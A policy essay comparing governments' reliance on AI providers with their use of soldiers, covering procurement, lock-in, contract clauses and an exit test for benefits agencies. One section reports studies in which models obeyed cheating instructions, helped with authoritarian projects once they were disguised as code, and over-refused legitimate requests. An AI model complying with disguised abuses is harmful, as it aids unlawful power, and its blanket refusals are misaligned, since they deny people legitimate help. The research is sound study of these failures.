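| Starlink in Ukraine | A minister's request, then soldiers' own uses | Musk | No one; Ukraine could only ask | Very high in 2022 |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | The unit put its archive on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, after journalists exposed the archive | Low; the unit moved its data within days |
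| Draft One | Police added it to Axon's cameras | Police chiefs, or prosecutors who reject the reports | The officer who signs, often with no first draft to check | Low while officers can still write reports |
| Palantir at ICE | Contract changes and orders without competition | ICE; judges can halt some data sharing | States got answers in court; an arrested person probably could not | High, by ICE's account |
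| Nevada's appeal rulings | A sales call, then a state contract | The department | The referee who signs; courts defer on facts | Low while referees can still write rulings |
| State benefits systems | Large contracts, extended when the law changed | The state | The state, on appeal; Indiana won damages from IBM | High; Indiana's lawsuit took ten years |
| OneGov chatbots | Offers of a dollar or less | The agency, the provider or the president | Little evidence | Modest; many agencies dropped Claude within days |
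| Patrols in Cali | The city's decision | The city or the army | The attorney general received one complaint | None; patrols ended after seven weeks |
| Soldiers as police in Mexico | Presidents' orders, then constitutional changes | The president or Congress | Sometimes no court would take the case | Rebuilding a civilian federal police force |
| Mexican customs and the Maya Train | Mostly decrees and agreements | The president or Congress | Civilian prosecutors charged naval officers | Replacing managers and recovering land |
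| Indonesian officers in civilian posts | Suharto's doctrine; later, agreements and a longer legal list | Parliament | Military courts | Manageable after 1998, because civilians were ready |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | Acts of Congress, project by project | Congress, by withholding money | A 1928 law blocks many flood claims | Untested, but nearly all its staff are civilians |

Some part of the state could have ended most of these arrangements. They differ more in how much the state would lose by ending them. That loss is greatest where nobody else is ready to do the work, as with Mexico's National Guard and Palantir's Maven.

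A trial with soldiers can suggest what to look for in agencies that use AI, but it cannot prove anything about software. Applying its findings to AI is well supported only if the same result appears in those agencies.

### Testing the likeness

Latin American presidents sent soldiers because the police were weak. Short-staffed American police departments have similar reasons to want Draft One, and Nevada wanted help with a backlog of benefit appeals, so the idea of a capable outsider filling a gap fits policing and benefits well but defence and intelligence badly. The National Security Agency is not a weak agency, yet some of its analysts were using Mythos 5 within days of its release, and no realistic number of Pentagon analysts could have watched all the drone video. A government with an excellent civil service would still buy AI models, though it might need them less in benefits offices.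 Maryland had reduced its food aid errors with more caseworkers before it turned to Claude.

There is stronger evidence that these roles grow by agreement rather than by statute. Most of the measures that gave Mexico's armed forces civilian work or money were agreements. Maven developed in much the same way, through memos and contract changes, and ICE added ImmigrationOS by modifying an existing contract. It is less clear that a vote would have changed the result. Mexico's Congress amended the constitution to put the National Guard under the defence ministry, and every party in Indonesia's parliament supported opening more civilian posts to military officers. The German ruling on police data analysis restrained officials more than either vote did, because the court told legislators what the law had to contain.

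The fear that a civil agency loses its skills once an outsider does the work is reasonable, but it is based mostly on analogy, and there is little direct evidence for it. Mexico's stalled police reform is suggestive, though it may have stalled for other reasons. The small targeting cells that use Maven show that the work needs fewer people, but they don't show that anyone has forgotten how to do it. None of the agencies in the table has published a test of whether its staff get worse at working without the model. Nevada could run one by having referees decide a batch of old appeals without the model now and another batch in two years.

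Popularity is a poor guide to whether army patrols or AI tools work. Residents of Cali asked for more patrols although the trial found no clear fall in crime, and police in Colorado praised Draft One for saving time although the Manchester trial found no such effect. In both cases people judged by what they could see. Some popular tools do work, however, such as Maven, which saves a great deal of labour. The political effects of patrols and AI tools also differ. Voters can see patrols and reward the mayor who sends them, but few know which software drafted a police report, so pressure to keep an AI tool is more likely to come from staff and managers.

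Secrecy protects both kinds of work from scrutiny, but companies are responsible for only some of it. Axon designed Draft One to discard its first drafts. The US government itself classified an evaluation of Maven, and it published neither its June order to Anthropic nor a privacy assessment for ICE's address-finding app. Mexico's government also used national security rules to withhold information about its railway. Replacing the companies with public suppliers would not have made either government release this information.

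AI models are also opaque in a way that armies are not. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called them "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A court can question a general under oath, but even a model's maker can't fully explain the model's answers. However, an auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a general. Whether the opacity matters in practice depends a good deal on outsiders having enough access to run such tests.

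### Troops, rivals and copies

The patrols in Cali seem to have made residents more willing to accept a coup. No AI case has a counterpart, because AI providers have no troops. This is due more to modern law than to the nature of companies. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes.

Seeking profit gives a company a reason to cut corners, but it also gives the government financial leverage that it lacks over its own army. Research on soldiers cannot show how large either effect is, so governments have to learn this from other contracts.

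Governments can also buy from a company's rivals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", according to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states could avoid threatening one another with powerful AI, notes that the Pentagon had also made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Mexico's president, by contrast, can choose only between the country's army and its navy, and commands both.

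A government with rival providers under contract may still be unable to switch quickly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) cites press reports that US forces kept using Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran, after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop, and concludes that Claude was too deeply integrated to remove. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months, so Claude's continued use in March suggests that commanders were unwilling to change models in the middle of a campaign, but doesn't prove that removal was impossible.

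Soldiers who withdraw take their skills with them, but an installed model stays behind. The Pentagon could have kept running its copies of Claude without Anthropic's help until newer models made them inadequate. An agency that reaches a model through the company's servers can lose it at once, as users of Mythos 5 found in June.

A company may also decline to sell for a particular use, whereas an army normally has to carry out lawful orders. A refusal matters more when the customer has no alternative, as the Microsoft and Starlink cases showed.

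The largest difference may be that one AI provider can serve many agencies and countries at once. Goodwin and Salem point out that several other companies' products already run on Claude. When an army fails, the harm usually falls on its own country, but the June order cut off users on several continents in one evening.

Shared suppliers also make errors less independent. Suppose 50 benefits agencies each interpret a new rule for themselves, and each has a 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average one agency will be wrong, and it may notice because other agencies reached a different answer. If all 50 use the same model with the same 2 per cent chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 2 per cent chance that every agency is wrong together, with no different answer to alert them. However, a shared error is quicker to fix once found, because one correction can reach all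 50 agencies. The army cases do not help us weigh these effects.

### Would a model refuse an unlawful order?

Rulers who seize power illegally have usually needed many people to cooperate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave, warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a ruler needs, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Goodwin and Salem make a related argument about civil servants. In Trump's first term, a career official's disclosure drew attention to military aid withheld from Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings, whereas a program processing the same paperwork probably wouldn't have alerted anyone.

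Part of the danger is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person who handles an unlawful order has one chance in a thousand of objecting, independently of everyone else. If *n* people handle it, the chance that at least one objects is:

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting to an order, the chance of at least one objection would be 86 per cent among 2,000 people and 2 per cent among 20. Those are roughly the sizes of the targeting cells in Iraq in 2003 and in the recent exercises with Maven. The calculation overstates the chance of an objection in the larger cell, since colleagues influence one another and most of the 2,000 would have seen only a fragment of the order. But a smaller staff leaves fewer people who could object, even if an officer still approves every strike.

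*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on obedience. People reported die rolls that paid from one cent for a one up to six cents for a six, so someone cheating fully would report only sixes. In one study, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent to do the reporting. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed.

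The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and cheating for a few cents is very different from breaking the law for a minister. The researchers did find that explicit prohibitions made the models less likely to comply with requests to cheat. The most effective prohibitions were strongly worded, specific to the task and placed in the user's own instructions, but an official who wanted to cheat would leave them out.

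The findings about the people giving instructions may last longer. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules, and only about 15 per cent when they could set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People who would not write "always report six" were willing to turn the dial. In the same way, a minister could tell a system to cut disability payments by a fifth without ordering anything unlawful, whereas a caseworker might have asked which claimants were supposed to lose their money.

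Newer tests give little reason to rely on models to refuse. For *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the researcher Andrew Hall asked leading models to help with authoritarian projects. Some refused direct requests, but all complied when he hid the request in code. This test is realistic because much government work reaches a model as code or data. For example, a query for everyone who visited certain addresses looks the same whether the visitors were burglars or protesters.

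Models often refuse requests, but not always for good reasons. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how 18 model versions responded to requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 requests. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but this did not stop them from refusing. A newsletter post by the same group, also called *Blind Refusal* (2026), reports that a follow-up study found models too deferential when people asked for help evading authoritarian measures like those in Hall's test.

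A model can also criticise some leaders but refuse to criticise others. In a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader (PBS, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, 2026).

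A model can't check a stranger's claim that a rule is unjust, so some caution is sensible. The tests also used general models, while a government may use a special version. Still, a model that helps an official carry out a disguised abuse and then refuses to help the victim get around it would be worse than no check.

Human refusal is not very dependable either. Australian officials carried on with Robodebt despite legal advice, and soldiers in Monterrey framed a man they had shot. No government in the table appears to have adopted AI because its staff had refused an order. The evidence supports only the inference that fewer officials means fewer people who might refuse, and that current models are not a reliable replacement for them. The fear that a government will use AI to carry out orders its own officials would reject is still a prediction.

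Building better refusals into models raises the question of who has the authority to decide what they refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often expect subordinates to question or override illegal orders, and that designers can make AI systems refuse some commands, though the right limits can be controversial. A soldier who refuses an order knows the circumstances and can defend the decision in court, whereas a model that refuses is applying limits its maker chose months earlier without knowing the case.

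US law now discourages such limits in military models. The D.C. Circuit listed Claude's training on its constitution among Anthropic's restrictions, and accepted that built-in restrictions could help justify excluding a supplier. A company that wants Pentagon contracts therefore has a reason to remove them. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In any case, Abiri notes that Anthropic told *TIME* that models deployed to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the constitution.

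### Who should set the limits?

Goodwin and Salem think policy is moving from legislation into purchasing. They object partly because political appointees can easily dominate a purchase, whereas career staff do much of the work on a new regulation. Hegseth's order to put an any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract is a good example. It determined which limits the Pentagon would accept from suppliers, and the public had no formal say.

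The best reply is that the law also governs purchasing. Goodwin and Salem complain of the "unreviewable discretion" of a cabinet secretary and company executives, but two courts reviewed Hegseth's decision, and one set it aside. Goodwin and Salem also point out that Congress used purchasing rules to restrict certain Chinese suppliers in a 2019 defence act. The courts examined how the government had treated Anthropic, but neither decided whether the Pentagon should use AI to analyse information about Americans. The people whose information it might analyse had no part in the contract talks. Goodwin and Salem are right about that gap, though a purchasing law could fill it.

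The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thinks the danger lies in the supplier's power. In April it filed a brief arguing that private companies should not dictate the terms of war (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Thayer, a senior fellow there, later added that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

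Thayer's principle is hard to dispute where a supplier has a real veto, as Musk did near Crimea. Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon's operations. A refusal to sell becomes a veto only when the government has no workable substitute, so Thayer needs to show dependence, not just a contract term he dislikes. The Pentagon cannot consistently claim both that it has many other vendors and that it depends on a single vendor. It could fairly claim that it has other vendors for the future but no immediate replacement in Maven. However, that would justify a planned transition more easily than the ban on all business that Hegseth announced.

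Others want more refusals. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that ethics statements and impact assessments achieve little if nobody has the authority to block a harmful use, because everyone involved can disclaim control. It proposes a legally protected veto over the transfer or deployment of AI when someone has identified a credible risk. The refusals by Anthropic and Microsoft worked better as warnings than as barriers, and they offer the proposal only limited support, because both governments could turn to other providers.

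Abiri makes the best case against relying on companies' consciences. He praises Anthropic for resisting, but says that legislatures and treaties should govern the use of AI to choose bombing targets, rather than "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". An essay in Lawfare makes a related objection to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution", because a political constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document is not meant to do that.

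Abiri also doubts that companies have tried hard enough to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for a model. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own, and a model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine measures without performing worse. Anthropic's much longer 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

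Public consultation would make a company's limits more representative, but a sample of Americans has no more authority than Anthropic to decide what Ukraine's army may do. Until legislatures act, a company still has to decide whether to sell, and Abiri's argument does not imply that it must supply something it believes is dangerous.

Singh and Reuel reject the idea that a company's gain must be the state's loss. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side's actions, and sort relations between states and AI firms into four types. Each type has a counterpart in the cases above:

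| Effect | Singh and Reuel's example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| A firm weakens a state | Russian interference in US elections through Meta's platforms | Musk's refusal to extend Starlink |
| A state weakens a firm | The European Union's digital and AI laws | The June order against Anthropic |
| A firm strengthens a state | DeepSeek's models in Chinese government services | Faster targeting with Maven |
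| A state strengthens a firm | US support for the Stargate data centres | ICE's purchases from Palantir without competition |

This framework describes the evidence better than a simple contest does. Maven strengthens both the US military and Palantir, and the June order weakened Anthropic but also deprived some American defenders of a tool. The framework's weakness is that almost any event fits somewhere in it. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of power and do not account for later effects, such as a state coming to depend on the technology that first strengthened it.

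Their framework also treats the state as a single party. When Mexico's presidents turned to the armed forces, they gained a fast builder and a loyal customs service, but Congress lost some control over money and citizens lost access to information. Palantir's tools likewise help ICE find people, but states had to sue before a court could learn how ICE had handled their residents' medical data. In both countries, the outsider strengthened the executive relative to the institutions meant to check it, so there is evidence for this effect from both armies and AI providers. Public ownership of the technology would not remove the problem. Australia's government ran Robodebt itself and still escaped effective checks for years.

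## Keeping the ability to leave: contracts, public capacity and changes of supplier

Few governments have replaced a working AI model in a core state function, so the best evidence about leaving a supplier comes from ordinary software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's products throughout its administration. The International Criminal Court decided to give up Microsoft's office software after its chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to his email. The US Navy could not move one of its cloud systems off Microsoft without rebuilding it.

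### Leaving Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein's government decided in April 2024 to move its staff to open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Niemeyer (2026) reports in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* that the project covers 60,000 computers. By the end of 2025, almost 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on converting workplaces and improving the new software. The savings would cover the year's investment in about seven months.

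The forecast comes from the ministry running the project, and licence fees are easier to count than the time staff spend adapting. A presentation published by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, gives some idea of that time. The state moved 41,500 mailboxes to a new email system and recorded more than 2,000 incidents, about one for every 20 mailboxes. Between January and August 2025, change managers, who help colleagues adopt new tools, worked more than 16,000 hours, equivalent to roughly 13 full-time jobs.

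The remaining fifth of workplaces still needed Word or Excel because some specialised government programs work only with them. The Army gave a similar reason for keeping Maven, saying that the software was easier to replace than its connections to other systems.

Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, said that far fewer than 80 per cent of employees could work properly with the new programs. He has a political reason to say so, but the number of converted workplaces doesn't show whether he is wrong. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports a study in which 49 per cent of state employees rated the change positively, a respectable share for a compulsory change of familiar tools. A comparison of how long the same tasks took before and after the change would be more useful.

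Replacing Windows is taking longer. In September, heise online (2026) reported that the state chancellery had moved just over 200 employees to Linux. Neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern now plans a similar change for more than 50,000 staff, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). Such plans don't always succeed. *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Hamburg wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020 and is trying again.

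The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, had a more urgent reason to leave Microsoft. President Trump had ordered sanctions against its officials, and in May 2025 the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was reportedly locked out of his Microsoft account. Microsoft denies suspending services to the Court. The Court is moving about 1,800 workstations to a German package called openDesk, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). It gave no timetable or technical details when it confirmed the move (Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*), so the case helps explain why an institution might leave a supplier but provides less evidence of what leaving costs.

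The International Criminal Court's decision to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk makes sense even if Microsoft's denial is accurate, because an American company has to obey American sanctions. The supplier of openDesk, ZenDiS, belongs to the German state (Brussels Signal, *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’*, 2025). Germany, unlike the United States, is a member of the Court. If ZenDiS withdrew, the Court could keep the software and pay someone else to run it.

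The Register reported in September 2025 that the Navy could not move a custom cloud out of Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. Toh and Mullins cite this as a case in which reliance on one vendor leaves the military little freedom to choose a better or more secure platform. A letter written in Word will usually open in another program, perhaps with damaged formatting. But if engineers build a system from one cloud's own databases, login tools and automated functions, they have to rewrite those parts to run it elsewhere. Among government AI systems, Maven resembles the Navy's cloud, while a drafting chatbot is easier to move, like the letter.

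### What a contract can secure

The main ways to keep a supplier replaceable protect against different risks:

| Instrument | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to data in a usable format | Lock-in | The work of rebuilding connections |
| Rights to logs and to run tests | Accountability gap | Lock-in, and claimants' lack of access to the logs |
| Notice before a model changes | Lock-in, by giving time to test | Sudden shutdowns |
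| Several suppliers | One company's leverage | Shared clouds, integrators and governments |
| In-house team | Lock-in and accountability gap | The AI provider's leverage |
| Publicly built or open-weight model | The AI provider's leverage | Weaker performance and the need to host the model |
| Limits in a statute | Leverage over permitted uses | Lock-in |
| Tested fallback | Lock-in and leverage | Accountability gap |

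In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-22, telling federal agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single AI vendor. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written a contract clause for purchases of large language models that handle government data. According to the law firm Bradley (2026), the memo directs all agencies to adopt requirements similar to those in the clause.

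GSA's first draft of its AI procurement rules, in March 2026, required open and standard data formats to prevent lock-in. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), it would also have given the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful use and barred a system from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. Standard formats make a supplier easier to replace. Such a licence removes the supplier's leverage over how the government uses the product, but may leave an agency just as locked in.

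GSA revised the draft in June and adopted a final text in September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may also add the clause to existing contracts. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October and overrides conflicting supplier terms. But GSA adopted it as an exception to its regulations. GSA can rescind that exception, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

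The final clause allows the government to suspend use of a model at any time. This protects against a faulty model, but an agency that can't work without the model will hesitate to suspend it. Continuity is harder to secure. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, warns that this wording doesn't guarantee access.

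The promise is even weaker when the agency buys through an integrator. If the AI provider retires the model, the integrator must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to supply the successor once it is available. An integrator can't sensibly promise more than the provider has promised it, so an agency that needs a firm date has to get one from the provider.

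AI providers sometimes give longer notice anyway. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire an older Claude model on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing service to close on the same day. An agency that keeps its tests on a supplier's platform may have to rebuild them just when it needs them to assess a replacement.

The contractor must also report changes that make a model less accurate or weaken its safeguards, within seven days of identifying them. A benefits office could decide thousands of cases with the altered model in that time. No notice period would have helped the customers who lost Mythos 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic itself had no warning.

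To narrow the accountability gap, the clause gives agencies a summary of an automated system's recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and reviewers' access. This is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The record could show that the software opened the wrong timesheet, but if the software misread the right one, the record could not show why. The contractor owes the record to the agency, so a claimant would still need a legal right to see it.

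Agencies may also run their own tests on the system as their staff actually use it. Testing is essential for a benefits office, but officials could misuse this right because the clause also lets them check for "unsolicited ideological content". The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know exactly what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the final wording leaves less room for political pressure on suppliers than the drafts did, but still leaves some (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

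When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including any versions of the model adapted for the agency, unless officials direct otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but an agency that hasn't taken copies first could lose material that its next supplier needs. The agency may also have to pay much of the cost of shutting the system down. Even if the government ends a contract because the supplier failed, the supplier's liability for these costs is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order and 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

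### Why two suppliers can fail together

An agency with two AI providers can move its work if one raises its price or objects to a use, so each has less leverage. The arrangement helps much less if both services rely on the same cloud. Suppose there is a chance *c* that the agency loses the cloud in a given year, and each of *n* providers independently has a chance *p* of withdrawing. The chance of losing every service is:

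*c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

If an agency uses two providers that share no dependencies, and each has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 per cent. If both rely on a cloud that the agency has a 2 per cent chance of losing, the chance of losing both is about 2.2 per cent, nearly nine times as high. With a third provider on the same cloud, the chance of losing all three is still 2.0 per cent.

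Two suppliers can also be subject to the same government. If the International Criminal Court had added Google's office software to Microsoft's, it would have been no safer from American sanctions. A foreign government would be safer with one American service and a model it can run on its own machines than with two American services, even if the model it runs itself is worse.

The problem is hard to avoid because few companies run clouds large enough for governments. Horton reports that Chad Bond of Zaizi wants British government departments to negotiate with these companies as a single customer. That could get them lower prices and better terms for leaving. But if the departments all ended up on the cloud that gave the best discount, a single failure would affect more of them.

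### Public teams and public models

An agency can use a right to leave a supplier only if its staff know how to leave. Toh and Mullins want the US government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of its AI systems, particularly the data that models learn from and process. The government would still buy commercial technology under their proposal, and they accept that building this expertise would be costly and inefficient at first.

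Government engineers who understand how systems connect reduce lock-in and can investigate a failure without relying on the supplier's account. But they can't keep a model running if the AI provider withdraws it from its own servers. A small team can also become a weak point. If only three people know how a benefits system works, the agency depends on them staying.

A government can reduce an AI provider's leverage by using a model that nobody can withdraw. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its weights and code and documented its training data, so governments can run it, adapt it and check what it was trained on. Apertus was far less capable than the leading commercial models at release, but some public work, such as sorting letters or translating leaflets, doesn't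 need a leading model.

Public funding doesn't by itself make a model's use accountable. A ministry running Apertus, a publicly funded model, on its own servers could still hide how it decided a case. It would have less excuse for doing so, since it could keep every version of the model and rerun the case.

Companies also publish the weights of some much stronger models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An agency that used Kimi would therefore get roughly what it could have bought from a leading company in early September, or in early June if it used Ergo.

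For most benefits work, it matters little that open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. Nevada spent more than a year and a half getting its appeals software ready, and the Pentagon's approval process for new software can take 18 months. How often an agency updates its model can matter more than which type it chooses. An agency that installed the best open-weight model once a year would be between three and 15 months behind the best closed model, or nine months on average. If it installed the best closed model on the same schedule, it would be six months behind on average.

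The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more in computer security, where a defender may face an attacker with a better model. Epoch AI put the gap in that field at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A security team could use a closed model for daily work and keep an open-weight one ready in case it loses access. The fallback would miss some flaws, but it would be much better than no model.

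These gaps are averages over benchmarks, so an agency has to test a model on its own cases. The agency also needs computers powerful enough to run the model and staff to keep it secure. If it rents the computers from a cloud company, that company gains leverage over it in place of the AI provider.

Many governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, and published weights don't show how a model will behave in every case. The GSA clause distinguishes between models released only as weights and "fully open" models, whose architecture, code and data are also public. Contractors must pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open ones. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had earlier objected that the June draft might exclude open-source AI altogether (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed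 industry concerns, comments show*).

### Limits set by Congress

Congress could settle some questions that agencies and suppliers now negotiate. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars federal agencies from buying certain telecoms and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and generally from contracting with firms that use such equipment. A similar law for AI could restrict a use instead of a company, for example by forbidding agencies to buy AI services that analyse Americans' location data without a warrant.

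Such a law would apply to every supplier, so an agency couldn't avoid the limit by finding a more compliant one. It would also spare companies from enforcing the limit by threatening to leave. But it wouldn't make any supplier easier to replace. A law that excluded particular AI providers, as Section 889 excludes Huawei, could increase lock-in by leaving fewer rivals. It would also be harder to enforce than Section 889, because officials can't easily trace AI-written code.

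### An exit test for a benefits agency

The surest way to find out whether an agency can leave a supplier is to have it practise leaving. Suppose a state office receives 2,000 ordinary applications for food aid a week, and its caseworkers can keep up only because an AI system reads the documents. Without the system, they could decide 800 ordinary applications a week after dealing with urgent cases. The figures here are illustrative, except for the time limits in US food aid rules, which are 30 days for ordinary applications and seven for urgent ones.

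The office normally takes 12 days, so it has 18 to spare. If it handles cases in order of arrival, the longest extra wait caused by an outage is the length of the outage multiplied by the share of new cases that staff can't handle by hand. The longest outage it can survive without breaking the law is therefore:

*T = L ÷ (1 − m/d)*

Here *L* is the number of spare days, *m* is the number of cases staff can decide by hand each week, and *d* is the number that arrive each week. The result is 18 ÷ 0.6, or 30 days, so the office must have a replacement working at full speed by then. If a better model let the office halve its staff, *m* would fall to 400 and the deadline to about 22 days. Managers could run this calculation before they cut jobs.

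On the first day of the test, an outside auditor tells the office to act as if its supplier had gone. Engineers set up a copy of the system and block the supplier's model, cloud account and login service. Real applicants still get decisions from the normal system, while a separate group of caseworkers processes copies of their files. The office passes if it meets all of these marks:

| Test | Deadline | Illustrative pass mark |
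|---|---|---|
| Decide urgent cases by hand | From day 1 | Every case within seven days |
| Move files, instructions and logs | Day 3 | All load, and 1,000 sampled records match |
| Decide old cases with the replacement | Day 20 | No more than 50 wrong out of 1,000 |
| Find errors planted in its drafts | Day 25 | Staff catch at least 80 out of 100 |
| Handle the normal workload | Day 30 | Equivalent to 2,000 cases a week |

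For the accuracy test, caseworkers first have to decide the 1,000 old cases again without the model. At half an hour each and $60 an hour, that would cost $30,000. A smaller sample would be cheaper but would measure the error rate much less precisely. If a model gets 50 cases wrong out of 1,000, its true error rate is probably between 4 and 6.5 per cent. If it gets five wrong out of 100, the rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent.

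Suppose the files move on time and the replacement gets 46 cases wrong, but staff catch only 61 of the planted errors and reach a pace of 1,700 cases a week by day 30. The replacement is accurate enough, but the office isn't ready to use it. Its reviewers may have learned to spot the old model's mistakes and need practice with the new one's. The backlog is also growing by 300 cases a week, on top of the 5,100 or so added in the first 30 days.

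The office could train its reviewers, keep more caseworkers or pay to have the replacement connected in advance. It should then repeat the test, and give the AI system no new tasks until the office passes. The office could also use the bill for the exercise as a measured switching cost when it next negotiates the price.
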